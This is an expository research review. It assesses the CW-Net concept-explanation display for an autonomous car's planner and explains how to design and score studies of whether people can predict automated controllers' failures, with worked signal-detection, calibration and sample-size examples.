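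This check works because the two beliefs lead to different predictions. Someone who blames the cone expects the car to drive on once the cone is gone, while someone who trusts the display expects another stop. The result is strong evidence against the cone explanation. It is weaker evidence for the group's own explanation, that the planner was matching the place to training scenes with a stopped vehicle. A kerb, a pole or a map feature could have caused both the high ASV score and the braking, in which case the ASV label would be wrong. ASV has a precision of 23%, so a reading where there is no stopped vehicle is not surprising.

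It is also unclear whether the original planner would have made the mistake that the display revealed. In CW-Net, the classifier is part of the planner, so a classifier error can cause the car to brake. The original planner would probably have braked there too, since CW-Net learned to copy it, but it might have driven past. Running the original planner at the same spot would have settled this.

The main change here was in the engineering. Tomov says the explanation helped the researchers understand, predict and ultimately resolve the fault. The preprint's account of the cone does not describe the driver taking over earlier or driving differently. A tester could have removed the cone without any display, but the display gave a reason to try.

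The cyclist case is the only one of the three in which the driver became more cautious. The researchers told the driver to engage self-driving at whatever speed felt safe while approaching a cyclist. That speed determined how fast the car then travelled. The cyclist crossed the car's path, swayed or stayed still. The car stopped safely every time in the first round, and the driver assumed it was responding to the cyclist.

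Throughout these tests, the BIKE probability stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this over time and, in a second round, engaged self-driving at slower speeds. The car now set off from a standstill closer to the cyclist, instead of taking a running start from far back.

The group later analysed the recordings and found that the car had detected the cyclist, but its planner lacked the input features it needed to take him into account. A rule-based backup had stopped the car. The driver's caution was therefore justified, though the driver did not know the full reason at the time.

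The best evidence from the track tests that the display affected behaviour is that the driver became less confident over a series of safe stops, which would normally make a driver more confident. But the account covers only one driver, with no comparison driver who lacked the concept display, and a researcher was in the car directing the tests. The dashboard's map also showed the detected objects and the planned trajectory. A green line running through a cyclist would itself have been a warning, so the BIKE reading may not explain all of the change.

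The driver's conclusion was correct, but the BIKE reading did not establish it, because a badly trained BIKE unit could have produced the same display. The missing inputs are a more basic problem than the training flaws the preprint suggests. If the planner receives no information about cyclists, the vector zᵢ contains little for any classifier to find, however many cyclists appear in the training data.

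A driver also can't use a reading that is always low to tell which approach is dangerous. It gives the driver reason to distrust the planner near all cyclists, so the driver started slowly every time. Starting slowly is a precaution taken before the car gets close, which is different from foreseeing a particular failure and intervening in time.

### Measuring a corrected belief

Kenny's group ran an online study with 120 participants to find out whether other people would change their minds as the driver had. The study recreated the key events of the three track situations and put participants in the driver's position. One group received the CW-Net explanation for each situation. The other received a generic explanation, so that both groups had a similar amount to take in. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's first, incorrect belief, for example that the cone had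 made the car stop.

On a 7-point scale, the average rating was 3.37 with the CW-Net explanation (standard deviation 1.63) and 5.46 without it (standard deviation 0.89). Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings, was 1.58, which is very large for a study of beliefs. The difference was significant in all three situations.

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so on average, participants who saw the explanation moved from fairly clear agreement with a false belief to only slight disagreement. Their ratings also varied more. If the ratings followed a bell curve, roughly a third of these participants would still have given a rating above the midpoint. The explanation seems to have made many people doubt the false belief without convincing them that it was wrong.

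The rating also measures only whether participants reject a wrong belief, not whether they hold the right one. A participant who stops blaming the cone may blame a faulty camera instead. In the cyclist case, someone could wrongly decide that the car's sensors had missed the cyclist. Either participant would give a low rating and count as a success.

Persuasion is a more serious problem for this measure. Participants who read the explanation learned that the car had stopped because of a supposed stopped vehicle, and then rated whether the cone was responsible. Those who believed the explanation would give the cone a lower rating, and they would probably have done the same if the explanation had been equally specific but false. The generic control explanation takes similar effort to read, but it doesn't offer a rival cause.

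A third group given a specific but false explanation would help separate the two effects. If its ratings fell just as far, the study would have measured how readily people accept what a car displays. If they fell less, participants must have been checking the explanation against what happened on the screen. This matters because the method's concept labels are often wrong, and a display that persuades people regardless of its accuracy will give them new false beliefs along with true ones.

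It would also help to ask participants what they think the cause is, and then to ask for a prediction in a case where the rival beliefs lead to different answers. For the cone test, researchers could ask whether the car will stop once the cone is gone. Someone with a corrected belief should get this right, and a follow-up a week later would show whether the correction had lasted. The study of 120 people measured only agreement, not whether participants could predict a failure or how quickly they would respond to one.

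Belief correction is still worth measuring because there is evidence that drivers' beliefs affect what they do. The AAA Foundation's *The impact of drivers mental models of advanced vehicle technologies on safety* compared 78 participants with strong or weak mental models of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Those with weak mental models were slower to switch the system off or steer when safety required it, and they got closer to the hazard. A modest amount of information about what the system does and its limits had been enough to produce large differences in the groups' mental models and then in their driving.

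The AAA Foundation result supports CW-Net's premise that correcting a driver's understanding of the car can lead to earlier action. But the AAA Foundation's drivers had an easier task, because they learned the functions and limits of a known system, which someone could explain to them directly. A CW-Net driver has to work out an undocumented fault from changing percentages, some of them misleading, while the car is moving. The AAA result therefore doesn't show that a live concept display would give drivers a good mental model of the car.

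### The later prediction studies

The Nature version also tests whether explanations help people predict what the car will do. MIT News reports that CW-Net significantly improved these predictions in online studies based on real driving situations from Las Vegas. It also reports that the group trained the later CW-Net on 130 million examples of scenes, each with several labelled concepts, a figure absent from the main text of the 2024 preprint. MIT News credits this large dataset with making the concepts accurate in a wide range of settings.

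That may mean the preprint's weak scores no longer apply, but the supplementary results of the Nature version still show mistakes in classifying concepts, according to The Rundown's newsletter article *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*. The 2024 figures describe only the earlier evaluation.

The Rundown also describes the design of two online studies in the Nature version. One had nine experts from Motional and 30 nonexperts. The other was about situation awareness and compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. It analysed data from 99 participants, after excluding people who failed attention checks. The researchers reported that participants predicted the car's behaviour better, and in the second study the improvement extended to surprising events.

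Speed and steering information is a more demanding comparison than the generic explanation in the 2024 study, because a falling speed already suggests that the car is about to stop. If people predict better with concepts than with this information, they are probably learning something from the concepts that the car's motion doesn't yet reveal. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because MIT News, Tomov and The Rundown don't report it.

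The Rundown reports that a person was driving the car manually when the researchers made the public-road recordings for the study of 99 people, so CW-Net's concepts cannot have caused what the car did. If participants had to predict how the car moved, they were predicting a human driver's behavior, and success would reveal little about whether they understood the planner. It would show that the concepts are a useful summary of the traffic ahead, since "approaching stopped vehicle" is a good clue that any driver will soon brake.

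If they had to predict what the planner would have done, the result is more relevant to CW-Net, but in that case the planner's choices did not affect where the car went. A planner that steers the car towards the kerb must then plan from that new position, which doesn't happen when a person is driving. Some failures build up this way, and recordings of human driving would contain few of them.

The MIT News headline is about predicting when self-driving cars will make mistakes, but the article reports on people's predictions of the car's behaviour, not its failures. Surprising events are closer to mistakes, but a surprising stop may be the correct response to a hazard that the participant hasn't seen. To show that people foresee mistakes, a study has to score their predictions of failure, counting false alarms as well as hits.

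How quickly people can use the display is also uncertain. The Rundown, citing the project page as of 6 September 2026, says drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and any production version would have to avoid distracting them. The project page also calls CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in a limited set of scenarios with one type of planner. In the cyclist tests, the driver noticed the BIKE reading only over a series of runs, all of which ended safely. A driver who first met the same fault on a public road might have only one approach to notice the reading, interpret it and brake.

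## How to test and score predictions of failure

To test whether people can foresee a controller's mistakes, a researcher needs cases where it failed, cases where it did not, and a prediction for each case from people who could not yet see the outcome. Several choices in building and scoring such a test can make a useless explanation look good.

### Preparing the cases

The researcher starts by defining failure precisely enough that someone who has never seen the explanations could apply the definition. "The car drives badly" is too vague, but two people reading the same log would nearly always agree on whether "within five seconds of the end of the clip, the planner selects a path that passes within half a metre of a person". Without a time limit, a prediction of failure could never turn out wrong, because every controller fails eventually. The researcher also has to specify whether the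 definition covers the planner or the whole car, because in the cyclist case the planner fails and the car succeeds in the same clips. A researcher who decides this after seeing the answers can pick whichever definition favours the explanation.

The next step is to choose cases that the participants have not seen. The failure-free clips need to be chosen as carefully as the failure clips. If every failure clip has a cyclist and the other clips show empty roads, people can get a perfect score by looking for cyclists. Good comparison clips show the controller handling the same junctions, weather and hazards without failing. The controller also has to be driving in the clips, which it was not in the public-road recordings for one of the CW-Net studies.

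Some experiments score participants only on cases where the system fails. In *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), participants watched a robot succeed in three videos and then fail in twelve, and after each failure they identified the action that had prompted it. This is a reasonable way to test diagnosis, but it would not work as a test of prediction, because someone who always expected failure would be right all twelve times.

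The researcher then stops each clip before the outcome, as psychologists already do with ordinary road hazards. Crundall (2016), in *Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers*, tested whether drivers could predict an imminent hazard, not how quickly they reacted to it. Predictions depend less than reaction times on how risky a person thinks the scene is. Crundall also found that accuracy depended on how soon the hazard followed its visible precursor, so the choice of stopping point affects the result.

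Song and Wolfe (2026), in *When do real road hazards become predictable?*, measured this effect. They showed 24 drivers excerpts of about a third of a second from 174 dashcam videos of collisions and near-collisions, and asked them to click where the likeliest hazard was. The excerpts came from two seconds before the first visible sign of the collision, half a second before it, the moment it appeared, and just before the filmed driver responded. Accuracy rose with each later excerpt, and most between two seconds and half a second. (The excerpts came in four successive blocks, so if the drivers saw the same videos in each block, familiarity may explain part of the rise.)

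If each clip has only one stopping point, an explanation could look useless because it is too early for anyone to predict the outcome, or unnecessary because everyone already can. It is better to prepare several versions of each clip, stopped at different moments, and show each version to different people. The explanation must stop at the same moment as the clip, and the software must compute it only from data recorded up to then, because an explanation computed from the whole recording could give away the outcome.

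The researcher must also decide whether people see the explanation before they predict. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people watch a learned agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted which object the agent would attack and gave a reason. They then saw its choice, along with an explanation if their group received one. Each explanation could help only with later predictions, so the predictions measured what people had learned about the agent. To test a dashboard display, the researcher should show the explanation before the prediction, because a driver would have to use it immediately.

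### Asking for the prediction

Researchers can ask participants, "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that the planner will fail in the next five seconds?" while showing them the definition of failure. A probability is more useful than a yes or no answer because researchers can convert it to a yes or no at any threshold and check whether the probabilities match how often the planner fails.

After someone predicts a failure, the tester should ask what will go wrong. Suppose a person predicts failure whenever a cyclist appears, and in one of those clips the car strikes a kerb. The prediction counts as a hit, but the person did not foresee that failure. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of language models that check other models' recommendations. They recorded a "right-reason hit" only when the checking model named the requirement that the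 recommendation had broken.

People can answer the follow-up in their own words or choose from a list. Ventsislavova and Crundall, in *The hazard prediction test*, compared the two formats for road hazards and found that both distinguished novice from experienced drivers, with no advantage for either. A list is quicker to score, but its options may draw attention to a hazard the person had missed, so it should appear only after the person has given a probability.

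### When someone intervened first

A prediction is easy to check against what the controller did if the controller was left running. On real roads, a safety driver often takes over first, so nobody knows whether the car would have failed.

The two easiest ways to score takeovers, discarding them or counting each one as a failure averted, both give wrong results. Suppose a driver supervises 100 approaches to a junction and takes over on 30 of them. The car would have failed on 14 of those 30, and it does fail on 6 of the other 70, so the driver has caught 14 of 20 failures and raised 16 false alarms. If the researcher discards the takeovers, only the 6 missed failures remain, and the driver's hit rate is zero. If the researcher counts every takeover as a failure averted, the driver appears to have caught 30 of 36 failures with no false alarms.

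A better method is to replay the approach in simulation without the takeover. The researcher restores the positions and speeds of everything in the scene just before the driver acted, and the contents of the controller's memory. The researcher then lets the controller continue and applies the original definition of failure to the result. The memory matters because a controller's next action can depend on what it has tracked so far, as it did in the Tempe crash.

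The hardest part of a replay is simulating the other road users. If the simulated cyclist follows his recorded path, he may swerve in response to braking that no longer happens. If he reacts to the simulated car instead, the outcome depends on how well the researcher has modelled cyclists. It makes sense to try both, and to repeat each replay many times with small variations. If the car fails in 45 of 50 runs, it is reasonable to call the case a failure. If it fails in 24, the case is better left out of the yes/no scoring, under a rule the researcher set beforehand.

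The simulator also needs to be tested. The researcher can restart it from moments in drives where nobody intervened and compare its outcomes with the real ones. Even a small error rate matters when failures are rare. If one case in 1,000 is a real failure and the simulator wrongly reports failure in 1% of the rest, it will produce about ten false failures for every real one.

In a driving simulator, researchers can script the failure so that they know what would happen without intervention. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the automated car followed a path that would end in a side collision with a motorcycle unless the driver acted. But every automated trial used this script, so a driver who always took over would have been right each time. Such a design cannot measure false alarms under automation.

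### Separating foresight from suspicion

Once the researcher knows each outcome and has turned each prediction into a yes or no, three proportions follow:

hit rate H = failures predicted / all failures

false-alarm rate F = false alarms / all failure-free cases

precision = failures predicted / all predictions of failure

A person can raise the hit rate just by predicting failure more often. Signal detection theory separates this readiness from the ability to tell failures from non-failures. It assumes that each clip gives the person some impression of trouble, stronger on average for failures, and that the person predicts failure when the impression passes a personal threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions for failures and non-failures, measured in standard deviations. A second measure, c, gives the position of the criterion. Stanislaw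 and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell failures from non-failures. A positive c means the person is reluctant to predict failure, and a negative c means the person predicts it readily.

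Suppose three groups each judge 100 clips, 20 of which contain failures. One group gets no explanation, one gets explanation A, and one gets explanation B. The last row gives the result of answering "no failure" every time.

| Group | Failures caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Accuracy | Precision | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8 | 16 | 72% | 33% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
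| Explanation A | 14 | 40 | 54% | 26% | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| Explanation B | 14 | 16 | 78% | 47% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Always "no failure" | 0 | 0 | 80% | – | 0 | – |

Explanation B has a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, so d′ = 0.52 + 0.84, which is 1.37 when calculated from unrounded values. Explanation A has the same hit rate but a false-alarm rate of 0.5, so d′ = 0.52 − 0 = 0.52.

Explanations A and B both raise the number of failures caught from 8 to 14, so a researcher who reported only the hit rate would miss the difference between them. B helps people catch more failures with no extra false alarms, while A only makes people more suspicious. The formula implies that people with a d′ of 0.59 and no explanation would also catch about 14 failures if they lowered their threshold until they raised 40 false alarms.

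Accuracy is an even worse guide. Someone who always answers "no failure" would catch no failures but still score 80%, higher than all three groups, because 80 of the 100 clips are failure-free and accuracy counts a missed failure the same as a false alarm.

A's pattern also appears in real experiments. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Those who received an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than those who had no AI help, and the shift in c was larger when the recommendation came with an explanation (−0.34) than when it did not (−0.19). There was no significant effect on d′, but each person judged only 20 puzzles, so the experiment could have missed a modest change in sensitivity.

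Chen and colleagues found a related effect in their AI checkers. The most susceptible checker wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations when they came with no account of how another model had supposedly checked them, and 96% when they came with a more detailed account. Pooled over the five checkers, the hit rate was already above 99% without an account, so the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit in detection. A test for drivers needs failures that people without an explanation sometimes catch and sometimes miss.

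The d′ formula assumes that the impressions follow normal curves with equal spread for failures and non-failures. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that researchers can test this assumption with ratings but not with yes/no answers. Stated probabilities are ratings, so the researcher can count every answer above 10% as a prediction of failure, then every answer above 20%, and so on, and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each threshold. The area under the curve is the share of pairs of one failure and one non-failure in which the person would correctly pick out the failure. If the assumption holds, the areas for the groups in the example are about 0.66 with no explanation, 0.64 with A and 0.83 with B.

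### Scoring the probabilities

Someone may rank the clips well but state unrealistic probabilities. The Brier score measures both faults at once, as the mean squared error of the stated probabilities:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability stated for clip i, and oᵢ is 1 if the controller failed and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Someone who knows only that a fifth of the clips in the example contain failures can say 20% for every clip and score 0.16, so this is the score to beat.

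Suppose people with explanation B predict failure in 30 clips, 14 of which are failures, and success in the other 70, 6 of which are failures. They state one probability of failure for each group. Well-calibrated people, whose stated probabilities match how often failure occurs, would say 47% and 9% and score 0.130. With no explanation, the calibrated answers would be 33% and 16%, which score 0.154. With A, they would be 26% and 13%, which score 0.156, so people with A would do barely better than if they said 20% every time.

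Calibration can matter as much as sensitivity. If the people with explanation B said 90% and 5% instead, they would predict failure in the same clips and have the same d′, but their Brier score would be 0.187, which is worse than if they ignored the clips and always said 20%. A driver who feels 90% sure may brake hard in traffic when the evidence justifies only a closer look. Researchers should therefore report calibration separately. They can measure it by grouping similar answers and comparing the average stated probability in each group with the share of clips that ended in failure.

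### When failures are rare

Test clips contain many failures because researchers choose them that way. If π is the share of cases that are failures, then

precision = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

If one case in 1,000 were a failure, explanation B's hit and false-alarm rates would produce 7 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones in 10,000 cases. About 0.35% of the alarms would be correct, compared with 47% in the test. For half the alarms to be correct at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 0.07%, which would require a d′ of about 3.7.

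This doesn't make B useless, because the value of an alarm also depends on what the person does about it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the standard result that the best criterion depends on how common the signal is, how well the observer can detect it, and the costs and benefits of each outcome. In a simple version, the person should predict failure when the evidence is more likely under failure than under normal operation by a factor of at least

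β = [(1 − π) / π] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If one case in 1,000 is a failure and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, β is 999, and someone with B's sensitivity should almost never predict failure. If a miss is about 1,000 times as bad, β is close to 1. The best policy then catches three-quarters of the failures but raises false alarms in about a quarter of the failure-free cases. That might be sensible if people respond to an alarm by glancing at the road, but not if they respond by braking hard in an emergency stop.

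The calculation also assumes that people would have the same hit and false-alarm rates on the road as in the test. These rates would probably change, because people who rarely meet a failure become less ready to report one. The many missed hazards in the laboratory study that the NTSB cited fit this pattern. A test with a realistic failure rate of one per 1,000 clips would need 20,000 clips to include 20 failures, which would take about 56 hours to watch at ten seconds each. It is more practical to tell every group how common failures are in the test, recalculate precision using the failure rate on the road, and repeat part of the test with a lower share of failures to see how far the hit rate drops.

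Calibration in the test does not carry over to the road either. When the display looks worrying, someone with explanation B would be right to predict a 47% chance of failure in the test but only about 0.35% on the road.

### Choosing the comparison groups

To see what an explanation adds, researchers randomly assign people to groups that judge the same clips with different information. In the simplest design, one group gets an explanation and the other gets none. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), for example, tested whether explanations helped people recognise the causes of an agent's failures by comparing 37 people who received explanations with 33 who did not. If the group with explanations does better, the content of the explanations may be the reason. But people in that group may also have looked longer because there was more on the screen, or become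 more alert because the display reminded them that the system could fail.

An uninformative explanation can control for the effects of extra reading and looking. It should match the real one in length, position and how often it changes, but carry no information about whether the controller will fail. A running description of the road surface might work, provided the surface is unrelated to the failures. Researchers should be careful about borrowing an explanation from another clip. It may mention a pedestrian who isn't there and make people's predictions worse, which would make the real explanation look better than it is.

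A comparison group that receives only a plain warning shows how much of an explanation's benefit comes from making people more suspicious. An explanation that does no better than the warning is not worth the driver's attention. The warning alone may well raise both hits and false alarms, as explanation A does in the example. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, all participants heard before driving that the automation "may falsely detect objects, potentially leading to collisions", so the experiment could not measure the warning's effect.

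A warning as specific as "this car sometimes misses cyclists" contains real information, so it could raise d′ as well as suspicion. That makes it a harder comparison for the explanation to beat, but a fair one if the developer already knows about the fault and could just tell the driver. If the software can compute a risk score, the researcher could add a group that sees only a light that comes on when the score is high. If people who see the explanation do better than that group, this would suggest that they gain something from its content beyond being told when to worry.

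### Testing new kinds of failure

Participants usually practise before the test, and the examples they practise on limit what the test can show. Suppose they watch the car fail to detect several cyclists, with an explanation each time, and then predict its mistakes in clips of other cyclists at other junctions. They can do well by remembering that this car has trouble with cyclists. That is useful to know, but they could have learned it from the failures without the explanations, and it will not help them when the car misreads temporary lane markings.

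Existing studies vary in how different their test cases are from the practice cases. In *Semantic-Based Explainable AI* (2021), people judged 16 robot failures without explanations and then 16 different ones, with explanations for some groups. The first 16 covered every failure type in the study, so the later cases were new examples of familiar types. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) moved people from simulated kitchens to simulated offices, which tests whether the benefit carries over to a new setting, although the robot could fail for the same reason in both.

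Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, gave participants an AI adviser for a simulated Mars landing. The adviser was right 60% of the time and failed under a specific weather condition, which participants were left to discover. The researchers scored agreement separately for right and wrong advice, so they could distinguish people who had learned when the adviser failed from people who had come to distrust it in general. This is a good test of whether people can learn one limit of a system, but it does not show whether they could foresee a failure with another cause.

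To test whether an explanation helps people foresee new kinds of failure, the researcher has to define kinds of failure by their causes and keep some of them out of the practice clips. For example, people might practise on clips where the car fails to detect cyclists, then be tested on clips where it misreads lane markings. If the explanation still raises d′, they are probably using what it shows about the controller rather than a remembered list of dangerous scenes. The test should also include familiar kinds, because a driver who uses the same car every day will meet the same fault repeatedly. The researcher should report the two results separately, since an average could hide that people can't foresee new kinds at all.

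### How many failures and how many people

A test with 100 clips can be imprecise if only 20 of them contain failures, because hit rates depend only on those 20. If a single person had produced each row of the example, the difference in d′ between explanation B and no explanation would be 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 1.69, so the data would be compatible with no benefit. About three-quarters of the variance in this estimate comes from the 20 failures, so adding failure-free clips would help little. Each group would need nearly 60 failures and about 230 failure-free clips to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large at the 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would take close to 400 failures per group.

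These figures treat every judgement as independent. If 30 people each judge the same 20 failure clips, the study has 600 judgements but only 20 failures. Suppose an explanation raises the hit rate by 30 percentage points on average, but its effect varies between clips with a standard deviation of 40 points. The standard error from the choice of clips alone is then about 9 points with 20 clips and about 18 with 5, however many people take part.

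Anderson and colleagues had 124 participants but only 14 decision points, and results varied so much between decision points that effects cancelled out when pooled. Chen and colleagues analysed 4,551 judgements but used the 19 tasks as the unit for their statistical tests, because repeated judgements of one task are not independent. In a study where people watch clips, a statistical model that allows for variation among participants and among clips also accounts for this dependence.

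*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* had only 12 to 15 participants in each condition, so a few unusually observant people could have noticeably changed a group's average.

d′ is also unstable when each person sees few failures. Suppose someone sees 5 failures and 20 failure-free clips, catches all 5 failures and raises 4 false alarms. The hit rate is 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual remedy, the log-linear rule, adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of failures and failure-free clips, which gives a d′ of 2.17. If the person had caught only 4 failures, d′ would be 1.47, so one clip changes the result by almost as much as explanation B does in the example. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, simulated thousands of experiments and found that the log-linear rule usually distorts d′ less than the main alternative,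 but always underestimates it on average.

For a claim about new kinds of failure, the sample size is the number of distinct causes, which is often smaller than the number of failures. If the 20 failures in a test come from four causes, the test includes only four kinds of failure. An explanation that helps people predict three of the four might help because it reveals how the controller works, or because those three causes happened to suit the display.

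## Laboratory evidence on predicting an agent's actions and failures

Suppose a simulated car runs into the back of a lorry. To test diagnosis, a researcher can show people a recording of the whole crash and ask what caused it. To test action prediction, the researcher can stop the recording a few seconds before the crash and ask whether the car will brake, change lanes or carry on. To test failure prediction, the researcher can stop it at the same point and ask whether the car is about to crash.

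A driver supervising a car has to judge whether it will make a mistake, and failure prediction tests this judgement. Results from the other two tasks may not apply to her, because people who diagnose a failure already know that something went wrong and only have to find out what, and people who predict an action don't have to decide whether it is a mistake.

### Diagnosing a failure that has already happened

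*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* found that explanations helped people a great deal in diagnosing an agent's failures. The agent had learned by trial and error to make coffee in a small game world, where recipes might call for lava or for milk straight from a cow so that people couldn't rely on common sense. The researchers trained it in surroundings that never changed, so that it would fail when they moved, blocked or removed something. Participants watched four videos of it failing. For each video, they chose which of four objects had been changed and which of four things had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

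All participants saw four still images from each run. Next to each image, the explanation group also saw a generated picture of a scene in which the agent would have acted correctly. For example, if the agent walks to an empty corner, the picture might show a stove there. To generate the picture, a world model, which predicts how a scene will change after a given action, first shows where the correct action would have led. A second network, trained on the same experience in reverse order, then works back from that result to the scene that should have come before it.

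| Change to the surroundings | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |

Across all four videos, people given the pictures were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for people without them. The difference was statistically significant for each video. Both groups averaged a little over three and a half minutes per video, apparently with no time limit.

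The cause of the failure was always a change to the surroundings, and the pictures showed what the agent needed to find there, so people could look for differences between the two. This is a good way to diagnose this kind of failure, but it requires knowing an action that somebody wanted and the agent did not take. A driver would normally know this only after the car had done something unexpected. The people who saw the pictures also reported more trust in the agent, although it had failed in every video they watched.

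A year earlier, *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) found no benefit from a different kind of explanation. Its agent drove on a simulated motorway and sometimes hit another car. For each crash, an algorithm looked for changes to the agent's last five actions that would have prevented it, such as slowing down two steps earlier. The algorithm favoured sequences with few and recent changes that would still have worked if the other cars had behaved somewhat differently. It found at least one sequence that would have prevented the crash in 89% of 247 cases.

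Gajcin and Dusparic tested the explanations on 60 people in two groups. One group studied ten crashes with the full explanation, which showed the action to change and what to do instead. The other group saw only which action to change. Both groups then looked at new crashes without explanations, and Gajcin and Dusparic scored nine of these. People picked out the action that mattered in 42.6% of cases after full explanations and 42.2% after the shorter ones. They found the right alternative in 17.0% and 18.5% of cases, respectively. Again, participants apparently had no time limit.

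The two results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. In the coffee experiment, the explanation stayed on the screen while people answered, and was compared with no explanation. In the motorway experiment, the explanation was removed before people were tested on what they had learned from it, and the comparison group had most of the same information. That experiment had no group without explanations, so both versions may have helped equally, or neither may have helped. A dashboard display stays on, so in that respect it is closer to the coffee experiment. The motorway experiment is better evidence of whether people build a mental model they can use on a new case.

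Its most worrying result is that people who saw the full explanations diagnosed the crashes no better, even though they felt more confident that they understood the agent and rated the explanations as more useful and more detailed. A driver with the same false confidence might watch the road less closely.

### Predicting the next action

The strategy-game experiment by Anderson and colleagues is from 2019, and its agent was simple, but it shows how far apart describing an agent and predicting it can be. The agent estimated the future score for each possible action a in a situation s, with a separate estimate for each of six kinds of reward c, such as damaging an enemy fort or losing a friendly one. It then added them up and chose the action with the highest total:

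Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the kinds of reward c

One group of participants saw these separate estimates as bars. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the scene that most affect the estimates. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

At the end, all participants described how the agent made its decisions. Those who had seen both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. But no group's predictions became more accurate over the 14 decisions, and when the agent's choice was counter-intuitive, all four groups were right less often than the 25% expected from guessing among four targets.

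People who did worse than guessing must have had a reason for choosing the wrong answer. At one decision, 77% got it wrong, many because they expected the agent to attack a weak tank that was threatening a friendly unit. The agent instead attacked a target worth more points. These people had a sensible idea of what a good player would do, but the explanations they had already seen did not teach them what this agent would do.

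More information sometimes made predictions worse. At three decisions, the group with both explanations predicted least accurately and the group with neither predicted most accurately. Some people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen, while people with neither could use a simple rule, such as assuming that the agent attacks the weakest enemy. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each later one, but the group with both explanations still ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined. Information that takes minutes to work through is unlikely to help a driver who must act within seconds.

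The bars did reveal a flaw to some people. The agent had learned its estimates while still trying random actions, some of which hit friendly units, so it overestimated how much it would lose from hitting them after it stopped acting at random. Only eight of the 124 participants pointed this out, and all eight had seen the bars. This is some evidence that an explanation can show a hidden fault to people without training in AI, but Anderson and colleagues did not test whether those who noticed the fault could say when it would matter.

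Explanations can help people predict an agent's actions when they supply the one fact people need. In an online experiment, 81 people predicted whether an agent crossing a small grid to reach a goal would go up or down. Some coloured shapes on the grid were dangerous, but participants were not told which. The researchers arranged for everyone's first prediction to be wrong. One group then read a sentence identifying the dangerous shapes by colour and explaining that the other route passed near them, while the agent's own route "feels safer".

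About 86% of that group got both of the next two predictions right, compared with 55% of people who saw only the agent's choice and 25% expected from guessing. The same shapes stayed dangerous throughout, so one sentence gave people enough information to predict the agent's later choices. The group did not do significantly better than people shown either of two numerical formats, a map of expected rewards or a comparison of average scores, but each group had only about 20 people.

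A supervising driver also has to know when the car will act. *AutoPreview* (Shen, Wijayaratne and colleagues, 2021) measured this in a pilot study with ten people. Five watched a three-minute video of a simulated autopilot driving. The other five watched a car under different control, with arrows showing when the autopilot would have changed lanes. Everyone then saw eight five-second scenarios and named the moment when the autopilot would be most likely to change lanes. The average error was 1.0 seconds for those who had seen the arrows and 1.5 seconds for the others.

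Half a second matters when a driver may have only two or three. But if the lane changes were spread evenly over the five seconds, someone who always guessed the midpoint would be off by 1.25 seconds on average, and neither group's average error was far from that. The question also told people that a lane change was coming, which a driver on the road would have to work out.

The teaching method may matter as well as the explanation. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, borrowed a technique from mathematics lessons, in which pupils explain and correct a wrong answer. Participants learned how two simulated robots chose their paths, for instance whether a robot would cross mud or go round it. All watched demonstrations and took practice tests with feedback. In these tests, one group predicted the path, another also explained their prediction, and the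 third explained and corrected a wrong path they were shown.

The study had 39 participants, 30 of whom returned for a second test a day or so later. Narayan scored whether they predicted the path correctly and how serious their errors were, and found no significant difference between the groups on either test. Average scores rose slightly between the tests in the two groups that wrote explanations and fell in the third. Narayan reads this as a sign of better retention, but these differences were not significant either. With only 8 to 12 people left in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Narayan estimates that a larger experiment would need 20 to 40 people per group.

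The learners in this experiment came up with their own explanations, and the wrong paths were based on common mistakes that people had made in an earlier study. The robots always took the best path according to their rewards. The method therefore teaches people what a robot will not do, and would need to be adapted to teach them how a robot fails.

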